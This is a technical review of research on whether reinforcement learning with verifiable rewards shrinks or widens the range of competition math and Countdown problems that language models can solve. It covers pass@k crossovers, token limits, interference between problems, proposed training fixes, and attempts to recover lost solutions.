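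Unfinished answers cannot explain these two losses. The length limit still cut off 7.8 percent of the starting model's answers but under 1 percent of the trained models', which put the starting model at a disadvantage. Letting those answers finish could only have increased the loss at large k. It would have reduced the trained models' early lead, but DeepScaleR's crossover remained supported even when Chen Yang counted up to 83 percent of the starting model's cut-off failures as correct. An audit of the lost problems found no correct answers that the checker had missed.

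The two 7-billion-parameter models are harder to interpret. AceReason stayed ahead at every k up to 128, and Skywork ended level with its starting model even though the limit cut off more of its answers. Size may not explain the difference from the two smaller models, because the two pairs also have different starting models. The number of attempts may also matter. When Wu and colleagues gave the same two larger models up to thousands of attempts on a different mix of questions, both lost more questions than they gained.

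### Up to 4,096 attempts

Released models differ in starting point, training data and length of training, so Chen Yang also trained five models from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four were trained with GRPO for 100 updates. Three of these differed in how many answers GRPO compared for each problem (4, 8 or 16), and the fourth had a weaker KL penalty. The fifth model was trained with SFT on 1,405 problems with written solutions.

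Every model first answered all 3,000 new test problems 256 times. They all then generated 4,096 fresh answers to each of the 700 problems that at least one model had solved eight times or fewer. The remaining problems did not need more sampling, because a model that solves a problem more than eight times in 256 tries will almost certainly solve it at least once in 4,096.

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model after 178 to 234 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000 (0.3 to 0.6 percentage points). For all four, the confidence band at 4,096 attempts included zero. Only the model trained with groups of eight met the criterion for a crossover, because its band had dropped below zero at a smaller number of attempts. The evidence for a persistent loss therefore rests largely on the agreement among the four models, which is weaker evidence than four independent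 results because the models share a base model, training data and test problems.

The SFT model stayed ahead of the base model at every k. At 4,096 attempts it led by 24 problems, and the uncertainty band for that lead was entirely above zero. SFT had an advantage because it trained on written solutions from outside the model. Still, the result agrees with Wu and colleagues' comparison of SFT and DAPO.

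Two features of the experiment probably make the loss look smaller than it would be in practice. The runs were 17 to 30 times shorter than those behind DeepScaleR and ProRL, and the longer GRPO run by Yue and colleagues lost coverage as training continued. The token limit was only 3,072, which again puts the base model at a disadvantage. In the earlier test of nine models, the same base model reached that limit on about 13 percent of its answers.

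The experiment also shows that estimates of coverage beyond the number of answers drawn can be unreliable. From the first 256 answers per problem, a statistical model predicted that one GRPO model would be ahead at 4,096 attempts and that the SFT model would be behind. Both predictions were in the wrong direction, although the uncertainty ranges were wide enough to include the true values. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts and one that it solves once in a hundred thousand will usually both have no correct answers among the first 256, but in 4,096 attempts the model will nearly always solve the first and seldom the second.

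### What the lead at one attempt consists of

Token limits also affect how much a trained model seems to gain. Shan Yang split the change in pass@1 for 20 released models into three parts: finishing, which comes from completing more answers within the limit; reliability, which comes from being right more often once an answer is complete; and reach, the net gain from newly solved problems. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any test set.

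Leaving reach aside, the split starts from a simple product:

pass@1 = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are correct.

Suppose a starting model finishes 60 percent of its answers and gets 70 percent of those right, for a score of 42 percent. After training, it finishes 90 percent and gets 75 percent of those right, for a score of 67.5 percent. The finishing part of the gain is the increase in the finishing rate times the new accuracy on finished answers, 0.30 × 0.75, or 22.5 points. The reliability part is the old finishing rate times the increase in that accuracy, 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 points. The two parts add up to the full gain of 25.5 points.

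At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. To check whether the starting models lacked the knowledge or just ran out of tokens, Shan Yang selected problems on which the trained models had finished more often and scored higher, then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens. On the problems selected at 4,000 tokens, the starting models' score rose from 44 to 80 percent, above the 68 percent the trained models had scored at the 4,000-token limit. On those selected at 8,000 tokens, it rose from 38 to 59 percent, closing most of the gap to the trained models' 65 percent.

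In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model already finished at least 93 percent of its physics answers within the token limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average, while the share of finished answers hardly changed. This helps anyone who asks the model each question only once, but it does not widen the set of problems the model can solve.

In 5,400 comparisons (18 model pairs on 300 physics problems), only the trained model solved the problem in 392 cases and only the starting model in 457, so one-sided wins were about equally common in each direction. Most such wins at eight attempts would probably disappear with more attempts. Of 121 problems that only the trained model had solved in its first eight attempts, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more. Given 24 more attempts, each model also solved about a quarter of the problems that the other had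 got wrong eight times. These results are consistent with training mostly making problems easier or harder, and making few newly solvable.

The study used only eight attempts per problem, which is too few to rule out the losses that Chen Yang found. Its findings may not apply to true base models, because the starting models already reasoned at length. The study is a preprint by a single author, who relied on language models to read many of the solutions.

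Reach also depends on which problems count as unsolved. A problem counts only if the model finished all eight answers and got them all wrong. If the count also included problems where the starting model got no answer right but left some unfinished, the net reach of ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, would be 6.7 points at its 8,000-token limit. Reach would stay at or below 1.9 points for the models whose starting versions already finished nearly all their answers.

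### Should a right answer count if the reasoning is wrong?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that base models often reach the right answer through faulty or incomplete reasoning, so pass@k overstates the base model's ability at large k. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct.

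Checking the reasoning by hand would be impractical at this scale, so they used an 8-billion-parameter language model as a judge and checked a sample of its decisions themselves. They tested one pair, the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model and its base model, whose curves had crossed in Yue and colleagues' tests. By the stricter count, the trained model was ahead at every k up to 1,024.

Their theoretical argument explains why training could improve reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that reason correctly. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. GRPO scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation σ. On average, attempts with correct reasoning then receive

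(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

and attempts with faulty reasoning receive

−p(α − β)/σ.

If p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the two scores are about 1.0 and −0.43. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more likely whenever correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

The proof assumes that each group of attempts is large enough to give stable averages and contains both right and wrong answers. That condition fails most often on problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones it is at risk of no longer solving. A model could therefore reason better on most problems and still lose the few correct solutions it had for others.

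The measured result is stronger evidence, but it covers a single pair and has two other weaknesses. If the judge rejected correct but untidy solutions, that alone could produce the trained model's lead, since base models often write untidily. The opposite error, approving faulty reasoning, would probably favor the base model, so it would not explain the lead. The result also conflicts with the small hand check by Yue and colleagues, which found sound solutions about as often for the base model as for the trained one.

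The objection probably matters less for the losses in DeepScaleR and ProRL. Their shared starting model had already learned to reason at length, so lucky answers should be rarer than in a true base model. But Chen Yang's checker looked only at final answers, so the starting model could still have solved by luck some of the 33 problems that each model lost.

### How large the remaining loss is

On competition mathematics, the best-supported estimate is that two small models had a net loss of about two percentage points at 128 attempts, losing about 3 percent of the problems and gaining about 1 percent. The net loss was about half a point or less in the controlled GRPO runs. The evidence did not support a loss for the two 7-billion-parameter models at 128 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' larger counts, those two models had net losses of 0.8 and 1.8 percent of the questions.

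Larger losses may still occur on harder problems or after longer training. The clearest candidates are the Minerva gap and the decline on held-back Omni-MATH problems during the longer GRPO run, both reported by Yue and colleagues. Neither has a paired confidence band, and the Minerva gap could shrink if the base model reached some of its correct answers by accident.

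## Why does reinforcement learning push correct solutions out of reach, and must it?

Nothing in the goal of reinforcement learning requires a model to stop solving problems. With the KL penalty, which many developers include, the goal is to find the model π that maximizes

average reward − b × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and b sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

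π(answer) is proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(reward / b).

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, e^(1/b), and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. For a problem that the starting model solves with probability p, the new probability p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/b) × p / (1 − p).

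With a factor of 20 (b of about 0.33), a success rate of 1 percent becomes 17 percent, and a rate of 0.01 percent becomes 0.2 percent. Every problem that the model could solve at all becomes easier, so pass@k rises at every k. The mix of correct solutions stays the same, so a method that made up a tenth of them before training still does afterwards. Without the penalty, the best possible model is always right, so it would not lose any problems either.

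Zhou therefore argues that the exact solution cannot explain the losses. They must come from the ways in which actual training departs from it.

### Learning from a handful of samples

Computing the exact solution would require the probability of every possible answer. Training instead samples a few answers per problem, often eight, and updates the model using only those. If the model solves a problem with probability p, eight samples contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8. That is 99.6 percent at p = 0.5, 34 percent at p = 0.05, 7.7 percent at p = 0.01 and 1.6 percent at p = 0.002.

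When all eight sampled answers to a problem fail, GRPO scores each one zero, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the group. GRPO strongly reinforces a single success among eight, scoring it about 2.6 against −0.4 for each failure, but successes are rare on hard problems. If a run visits every problem 20 times with groups of eight, a problem with a constant 1 percent success rate has a 20 percent chance of never producing a success. At a 0.1 percent success rate, the chance is 85 percent.

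The same handicap applies to individual tokens. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive how much a training step changes the score z of a token v, on average, before the softmax:

E[Δz(v)] = η π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)],

where η is the learning rate, π(v) the token's current probability, A(v) its advantage (how much better than average the answers containing it did), and the sum runs over all other tokens u. Because π(v) multiplies everything, a token that the model almost never chooses hardly moves, even if it begins the only correct solution. Meanwhile, each time training raises the probability of a common token, the probabilities of all the others must fall.

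This explains why rare solutions fail to improve, but it doesn't fully explain why models lose them. Most of the losses in the earlier sections appeared on test problems that the model never trained on, so what it learned on other problems must have affected its performance on these.

### How one problem's training affects another

All problems share the same weights, so an update that helps with one problem also changes the answers to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express this effect in a formula. Suppose the model takes a small training step on answer y to problem x. The log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ then changes by approximately

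η × K × A(x, y),

where K is the dot product of the two answers' gradients, the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each answer more likely. If the two directions agree, reinforcing one answer also reinforces the other. If they oppose each other, reinforcing the first makes the second less likely.

K takes too much computation to calculate for a large model, so Nguyen and colleagues measured its effects instead. Before training small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, they had each starting model write four answers to each problem. They tracked the probability of those answers during training. As training continued, each update had more influence on answers outside its own batch, and its effect on the starting model's correct answers became more negative. Average pass@1 on four test sets rose throughout, while pass@256 fell below the starting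 model's after about 300 steps.

They call the result winner-take-all. Problems that the starting model often solves produce successes, which training reinforces, leading to more successes. Problems that it rarely solves provide no training signal, and the model's performance on them is exposed to side effects of updates from other problems.

The evidence for interference is good, but the evidence that it makes models lose the ability to solve problems is weaker. The probability of a particular correct answer also falls when the model switches to a different correct solution or to different wording. Nguyen and colleagues found that stronger negative interference between two checkpoints was associated with a larger drop in pass@128. But both grow as training continues, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

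GRPO's scoring rule may favor the winners further. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how much weight a training rule gives to a problem with success rate p, averaged over many samples. Plain reinforcement learning gives every problem the same weight, 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its weight is

1 / √(p(1 − p)).

The weight is 2 for a problem solved half the time and about 10 for one solved either 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, so it boosts easy problems as well as hard ones. The paper only conjectures that the extra weight on easy problems contributes to the loss of coverage. Small groups limit the effect, since at a 99 percent success rate more than nine in ten groups of eight contain no failure and so cause no update.

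### Training on problems the model already solves

Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, locate the harm in updates that can no longer bring any benefit at large k. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and its true rate is about that high, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is already

1 − (7/8)^256,

which differs from 1 by about one part in a quadrillion. Raising the rate further improves pass@1 but cannot add anything to pass@256. The updates still change the shared weights, and so can still damage other problems.

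They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Over the run, the share of training weight on problems solved seven or eight times out of eight grew from 16 to 64 percent. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising after the fifth pass, from 69 to 77 percent, but accuracy on held-back problems stalled at about 72 percent. On the average of Minerva and OlympiadBench, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Stopping after five passes would have avoided the drop in pass@256 and given up only 0.4 points of pass@1.

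One success in eight attempts is weaker evidence that a problem is solved than the argument assumes. A problem with a true success rate of 1 percent produces at least one success in about one of every thirteen groups of eight, and its pass@256 is 92 percent, so there is still room for improvement. A benchmark with many very hard problems will produce many such chance successes. The timing result doesn't depend on this, and it agrees with the longer GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, in which most of the gain at one attempt came early and most of the loss at 256 attempts came late.

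### Equal problems, unequal outcomes

Chen Yang found that problems with the same success rate before training often have quite different rates afterwards. This conflicts with the common summary that training sharpens a model, making easy problems easier and hard ones harder, because sharpening should leave those rates similar. The starting model that DeepScaleR and ProRL share solved two of the AIME24 questions 14 times each in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

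Sampling luck cannot explain this. When Yang split the 128 attempts into halves, the trained model solved the first question 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and it never solved the second question in either. Across the 1,060 competition problems, 38 percent of ProRL's results fell outside the range that a single before-and-after curve would allow, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. He rejected the single curve in all 20 comparisons he ran, including those with SFT models.

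Such scatter lowers pass@k even when the average success rate rises. Training raised the average rate on the two AIME24 questions from 11 to 41 percent. Yet the starting model would nearly always solve both within 128 attempts, and the trained model solves only one. If both questions had risen to 41 percent, the trained model would solve both. Scatter lowers pass@k because the curve 1 − (1 − q)^k flattens as the success rate q rises. At large k, going from 41 to 82 percent adds almost nothing to pass@k, while going from 41 percent to zero means the model never solves the problem.

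Yang's fitted models suggest that training raises success rates on hard problems on average, contrary to the sharpening account. When he replaced the scattered outcomes at each difficulty with their average, ProRL's crossover disappeared and DeepScaleR's moved from 23 attempts to 51. The starting model solved 27 of the problems exactly once in 128 attempts. The trained models solved some of these at a median of seven times the old rate, but DeepScaleR never solved 59 percent of them and ProRL never solved 44 percent.

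Those last two figures overstate the damage. A problem with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37 percent probability of going unsolved in 128 new attempts, and the probability is higher if the one success was lucky. For problems this hard, chance may explain most of the apparent losses, but it cannot explain a question that drops from 14 successes to none, or a typical sevenfold gain.

Yang attributes the difference between problems where training improves the success rate and those where correct solutions vanish to how the wrong answers are distributed. His analysis uses a variant of the exact solution in which training also raises the starting model's probabilities to a power above one, which favors answers that were already likely. For example, suppose two problems each have a single correct solution that the model gives 10 percent of the time. On the first problem, the other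 90 percent goes to one wrong answer. On the second, it is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers. If training squares all the probabilities, multiplies the correct answer's by 5 as the reward, and rescales, the success rate falls to about 6 percent on the first problem and rises to about 85 percent on the second.

Several of his measurements fit this explanation. On the problems that DeepScaleR and ProRL lost the ability to solve, a single wrong answer made up 51 to 58 percent of the attempts, compared with 32 percent on equally hard problems that the models still solved. In half the cases, that answer was also the starting model's most common mistake. In his controlled runs, GRPO cut the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, and SFT cut it to 8.6. A stronger test would measure how concentrated the wrong answers are before training and check whether that predicts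 which problems the model loses.

The SFT model in those runs also showed scatter, but it stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 4,096. Scatter therefore lowers coverage only when it pushes the success rates on enough problems close to zero.

### Training rules that keep or widen coverage

If the losses depend on which problems produce the updates, changing the mix of problems should reduce them. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight. This requires scoring each wrong answer as −1 rather than relative to the group, so that a group of failures still pushes the model away from its answers. On two hard benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training only on problems with more successes tended to produce declines, which grew with the number of successes.

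Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k. For a known success rate p, the gain from a small increase in p is proportional to

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

Since p is unknown, BBG averages this over the values of p that are plausible given the number of successes in eight attempts. With k set to 16, as in the main experiments, the weights are about 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for problems with zero, one, two and three successes. BBG skips problems with four or more. It also uses an existing method that reduces the reward for right answers to 0.3 of its normal weight. That method alone scored below the base model at 256 attempts on three of the four benchmarks, so the choice of problems does help.

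Yao and colleagues change which answers are used for training, rather than which problems. Their variant, GRPO-N, makes below-average answers less likely but does not reinforce above-average ones. The probability that an answer loses is spread across the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so rare correct solutions gain a little instead of losing probability to a more common answer. Zhou's method, per-problem base anchoring (PBA), has the base model attempt each training problem eight times. If it never succeeds, PBA replaces the usual update on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

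All scores in the following table are pass@256 in percent. In the BBG rows, "ordinary training" means REINFORCE, which does not use group comparison. In the other rows, it means GRPO. BBG and GRPO-N started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on MATH. PBA started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on Omni-MATH.

| Method | Test set | Base model | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBG | MATH500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
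| BBG | OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| BBG | Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| BBG | AIME25 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| GRPO-N | AMC23 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| GRPO-N | AIME24 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| GRPO-N | AIME25 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| PBA | Omni-MATH | 69.1 | 68.3 | 73.0 |

BBG prevents a loss of coverage more clearly than it expands coverage. On its three larger test sets, it finished within half a point of the base model, while ordinary training lost 4 to 10 points. It also kept most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy, which rose from 24.4 to 37.1 percent on Minerva, for example.

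The large gains are all on AIME25, which has 30 questions, so BBG's 10-point gain amounts to three questions and GRPO-N's 20-point gain to six. The same base model scored 53.3 percent on this test in one paper and 46.7 percent in the other, a difference of two questions before any training. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, GRPO did not fall below the base model on any of the three contests, so there was no loss for GRPO-N to prevent.

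Zhou's improvement is an average over three training runs, but his figures need independent confirmation. In his first GRPO run, the scores at 1 and 256 attempts were 25.1 and 68.3 percent on Omni-MATH and 74.4 and 97.2 percent on MATH500. Yue and colleagues reported the same four scores for GRPO after 150 steps, although Zhou describes a run of 1,000 steps. He also reports an average of 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solves, but only 201 lost problems overall, which should include the 654.

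Another approach is to change the training objective. Training directly for pass@k weights each problem by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the same quantity BBG uses. With k = 16, a problem solved 1 percent of the time gets a weight of about 14, while one solved half the time gets a weight near zero. The group reward of Takashiro and colleagues serves the same purpose.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids having to choose a k. Its method, MaxRL, maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate, log p, where ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average of p. The logarithm can be written as a sum over every number of attempts:

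log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Maximizing log p therefore improves pass@k for every k, with less weight on larger k, while ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only pass@1. The log p objective weights each problem by 1/p, so a problem solved 1 percent of the time counts about a hundred times as much as one the model nearly always solves.

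This takes a one-line code change. The usual rule adds up the updates from the correct answers and divides by the number of answers sampled, while MaxRL divides by the number of correct ones. One correct answer in a group of 16 then gets the same total weight as 16 correct answers would. MaxRL therefore makes better use of rare successes, but it still learns nothing from a group without one.

The paper tested MaxRL on Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems. At the larger sampling budgets, GRPO fell behind the base models. MaxRL beat both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight combinations of model and test set, and its pass@1 roughly matched or exceeded GRPO's. This is the broadest evidence that a model can improve its single-attempt accuracy without losing coverage, but the paper tested only small models.

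Nguyen and colleagues also report rising pass@k with SELF, which trains only on problems with a low success rate and penalizes forgetting the starting model's answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@k rose throughout the run with SELF but declined with GRPO.

### Whether longer training brings the solutions back

Yao and colleagues propose that coverage shrinks early in training and expands later. At first, training reinforces a common good answer, and the model hardly ever samples a rare, better one. Once the common answer's probability is close to 1, it can't rise much further. The rare answer then scores above average whenever it appears, and it gradually takes over. In their simulation of a choice among three options, the probabilities followed this course.

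The simulation depends on the rare option earning a higher reward than the common one. In mathematics, every right answer earns the same reward. If the common answer is right, the model already solves the problem, and there is no reason for a rarer solution to replace it. If the common answer is wrong, a rare right one scores higher, but the result again depends on whether it appears in a small group. In real training, both the 20-pass run and the longer GRPO run lost coverage as they continued, though neither was long enough to rule out a recovery after thousands of steps.

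ProRL is the main test of prolonged training. According to Yao and colleagues, its developers argue that other studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities could form. Nguyen and colleagues report that the developers also blame starting models that specialized too heavily in mathematics during pretraining. Despite its longer training, ProRL still showed a net loss, both on Chen Yang's competition problems and in Wu and colleagues' larger counts. Its clear gain came on the 20-vertex graph-coloring puzzles, which belong to a collection it had trained on.

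*AuXSpec* found a similar gain in another specialized task, writing formal specifications for programs, where reinforcement learning raised an SFT model's pass@256 from 85.7 to 96.3 percent. This result leaves open how either model compares with the base model. Both cases suggest that reinforcement learning can widen coverage on a task the starting model has had little training on. On competition mathematics, which Qwen's mathematical models were trained on extensively in pretraining, reinforcement learning may add less coverage and remove more.

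## Can solutions lost in reinforcement learning be brought back?

Some lost solutions can be brought back, sometimes with very little help. In a number puzzle, a reinforcement-trained model had stopped using certain opening steps, but it could often finish a solution from them when experimenters wrote the first number and operator. But on a small share of competition problems, trained models kept giving the same wrong answer, and for a few of these problems even thousands of tokens of a correct solution rarely helped. The methods that recover the most usually restore an earlier version of the model.

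### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

In competition mathematics, nobody can list every valid solution to a problem, so it is hard to tell whether a model has stopped starting a solution or can no longer finish it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using Countdown, a puzzle for which a program can list every solution. The player has to combine three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. (Qiancheng Zhou is not the Zhou who proposed per-problem base anchoring.)

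With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, for example, 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − (5 + 7) both work. Both start with "4 ×", so they share what Zhou and Li call an entrance, meaning the first number and the first operator. Their 150 test problems had 379 workable entrances, or about 2.5 each. The chance of solving a problem through a given entrance is then a product:

P(solve through the entrance) = P(start there) × P(finish correctly, having started there).

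They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the puzzle with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with a second network's prediction. At regular points in training, they drew 320 answers per problem and measured solution coverage. This is the share of a problem's listed solutions that appeared at least once, averaged over the problems. All figures in the table are percentages.

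| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 7.6 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| Step 25 | 0.5 | 21.8 | 41.6 | 18.9 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 75 | 12.9 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 28.3 |
| Step 150 | 32.3 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Between steps 50 and 275, solution coverage fell by two thirds while pass@1 rose a little under sixfold. (The paper's text calls the rise "more than fiftyfold", which its own table contradicts.)

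However, Zhou and Li measured the loss against step 50 of reinforcement learning, not against the base model. They chose step 50 because it was the first checkpoint with stable formatting, whereas the base model used the required format less than 3 percent of the time. The base model scored worse than the final model on every measure in the table, including pass@256 and solution coverage, but these scores probably understate what it could do because of its formatting problems. The experiment therefore shows that training brought many solutions into use during the first 50 steps and pushed most of them out of use over the next 225. It doesn't show that the final model lost anything the base model would have produced in ordinary use.

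They found the same decline in a public series of checkpoints that another developer trained with GRPO from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 12.1 to 42.9 percent on 135 of the problems, but pass@256 fell from 75.0 to 62.1 percent and solution coverage fell from 46.7 to 26.8 percent. This comparison also starts partway through reinforcement learning.

A model can lose some of its solutions to a problem and still solve it, which is enough for someone who only wants the answer. On the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, solution coverage fell from 56.4 to 28.6 percent. Zhou and Li give a more familiar example from GSM8K. A man bakes 15 more cookies than he intended, drops 5 and has 110 left. He had intended to bake twice as many as last year, and the question is how many he baked last year. Qwen2.5-7B worked backward from 110 in 10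 of its 59 correct answers. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version never did so in 64 attempts and set up the equation from the start in 53 of them.

### The 33 puzzles that dropped out

The PPO model solved 91 of the 150 puzzles at step 50. By step 275 it solved 58 of those 91 and no new ones. Zhou and Li then gave the final model up to 2,048 attempts at each of the 33 lost puzzles, and it solved none. It solved all 33 comparison puzzles within 64 attempts, but this was expected because they came from the 58 it was already known to solve. Zero successes in 2,048 attempts implies that the chance of success on a single attempt is below about 0.15 percent for each lost puzzle.

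That limit holds only for the way they sampled, which may have been part of the problem. On the 33 lost puzzles, none of the final model's first 320 attempts contained an answer that the checker could read. Over all 150 puzzles, 29.0 percent of its attempts contained a readable answer and 28.5 percent were correct, so nearly all its failures were attempts without a readable answer.

The evaluation's length limit is a likely reason. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens per attempt during training but only 256 during evaluation. A model that has learned to try one combination after another until something works would often run out of space. Zhou and Li tested the limit's effect by shortening answers they had already collected, which cannot show what the model would have done with more room. The GRPO comparison is less open to this objection because its evaluation allowed 1,024 tokens and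 about 94 percent of the final model's outputs had the right format.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model's ability to solve at least some of the lost puzzles was suppressed rather than removed. They took the final model's failed attempts at 32 of the 33 puzzles, cut each one at the point where the model was ready to try again, and let it continue. With no calculation added, 11.7 percent of the continuations reached a valid solution. The rate was 22.7 percent when they added the first number and operator of a workable solution, and 6.9 percent when they added an opening that could not lead to one.

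### Writing the first step for the model

Zhou and Li argue that training mostly affects which solutions a model starts and does little harm to its ability to finish them. They measured the probability the model assigned to 1,530 valid solutions, written by their program, at steps 25 and 275. Up to the first operator, the average token became about 90 times less likely (a drop of 4.50 in natural log probability). After the first operator, it became about 1.3 times less likely (a drop of 0.28). The opening is short, so the difference is smaller over the whole solution, where the opening tokens lost 8.5 in total log probability and the rest lost 3.1. Because the program wrote these solutions, not the model, some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model tends to begin an answer.

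Zhou and Li tested this more directly by writing the opening for the model. They added a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *" and counted how often the model finished with a valid solution that used that entrance. For the final PPO model, the rate rose from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. Choosing the remaining steps at random would have succeeded about 7 percent of the time. The step-50 model reached only 11.3 percent with the same help, so the model had become better at finishing solutions even as it used fewer entrances.

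The clearest cases are 28 openings that the model used in at least 5 percent of its answers at step 50 but in none of 320 answers at step 275. When given these openings, the final model completed 52.9 percent of its attempts, compared with 47.5 percent at step 50, a difference within the range of chance.

Openings taken from the model's own successful answers, cut just after the first operator, led to a correct solution 99.9 percent of the time, but their reasoning already contained the plan. Zhou and Li therefore used only openings written by the program, which didn't reveal the rest of the solution. These still gave some help, because the program chose openings that could lead to a correct solution.

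The size of the rescue also needs qualifying:

- With the opening supplied, the PPO model found some valid solution in 26.1 percent of attempts, about the same as the 28.5 percent it managed in ordinary sampling.
- For the GRPO model, the opening raised completion through the chosen entrance from 10.4 to 18.8 percent but lowered overall success from 43.4 to 35.4 percent.
- On the 82 puzzles with four numbers, the PPO model completed only 4.9 percent of the supplied openings, against 1.3 percent for random choices.
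- On a separate set of 276 entrances that the final model never used, completion was 8.7 percent.

An opening mostly steers the model toward a different solution and does not make it better at the puzzle. It works best when the model once used that opening often.

Zhou and Li found something similar in ordinary mathematics. They gave the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model first calculations that its base model often used but that the trained model had not produced in 64 attempts. Starting from these, the trained model succeeded in 85.0 percent of its attempts on GSM8K and 71.3 percent on MATH500. But across six benchmarks, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) was nearly the same for the two models, at 75.4 percent for the base model and 76.0 percent for the trained one. The supplied calculations therefore probably restored mostly alternative routes to problems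 that the trained model could already solve.

### Prompts, temperature and an earlier checkpoint

If the model has only stopped using certain openings, a different prompt might bring them back. Zhou and Li compared several remedies on 100 of the puzzles, with 64 attempts per puzzle. Here they are sorted by what each one adds from outside the final model.

| Remedy | Brought in from outside | pass@1 (%) | Solution coverage (%) |
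|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Prompt asking for a different valid method | nothing | 28.2 | 12.5 |
| Temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 | nothing | 26.4 | 12.7 |
| Forcing a different first operator | an operator that can work | 28.6 | 10.4 |
| Mixing in step-50 token scores in the answer only | step-50 model | 26.9 | 10.5 |
| Mixing in step-50 token scores during reasoning | step-50 model | 27.7 | 12.4 |
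| Averaging layers 20–28 with their step-50 weights | step-50 model | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Taking half of the attempts from step 50 | step-50 model | 16.1 | 21.1 |

Zhou and Li conclude that prompting fails, based on one prompt that gained 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.8. Yet they count mixing in the early model's scores during reasoning as a success, with a gain of 1.3 points. A fairer reading is that both methods helped slightly, if at all.

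They also underrate the effect of temperature. In a separate test on all 150 puzzles, they tried 20 combinations of sampling settings on the final model. The best used a temperature of 2.0 and discarded any token less than 5 percent as likely as the most likely one, which keeps the output from turning into noise. Solution coverage rose from 10.8 to 19.4 percent and pass@64 from 37.7 to 46.7 percent, close to the step-50 model's 50.0 percent at the usual temperature. That score requires correct answers to at least 70 puzzles, while the final model solved 58 at the usual setting. However, pass@1 fell from 28.4 to 23.8 percent. Picking the best of 20 settings probably overstates the gains a little, and they didn't try the same settings on the step-50 model. Still, this is the largest recovery in the study achieved without adding anything to the model.

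The most effective remedies all reuse the model from step 50 of training. Averaging in its late-layer weights raised solution coverage by 37 percent, to 15.2 percent, without lowering pass@1, but that is less than half of what the step-50 model covered with 320 attempts. Taking half the attempts from the step-50 model nearly doubled solution coverage but cut pass@1 by 11.7 points. In both cases, the step-50 model may be supplying the missing solutions.

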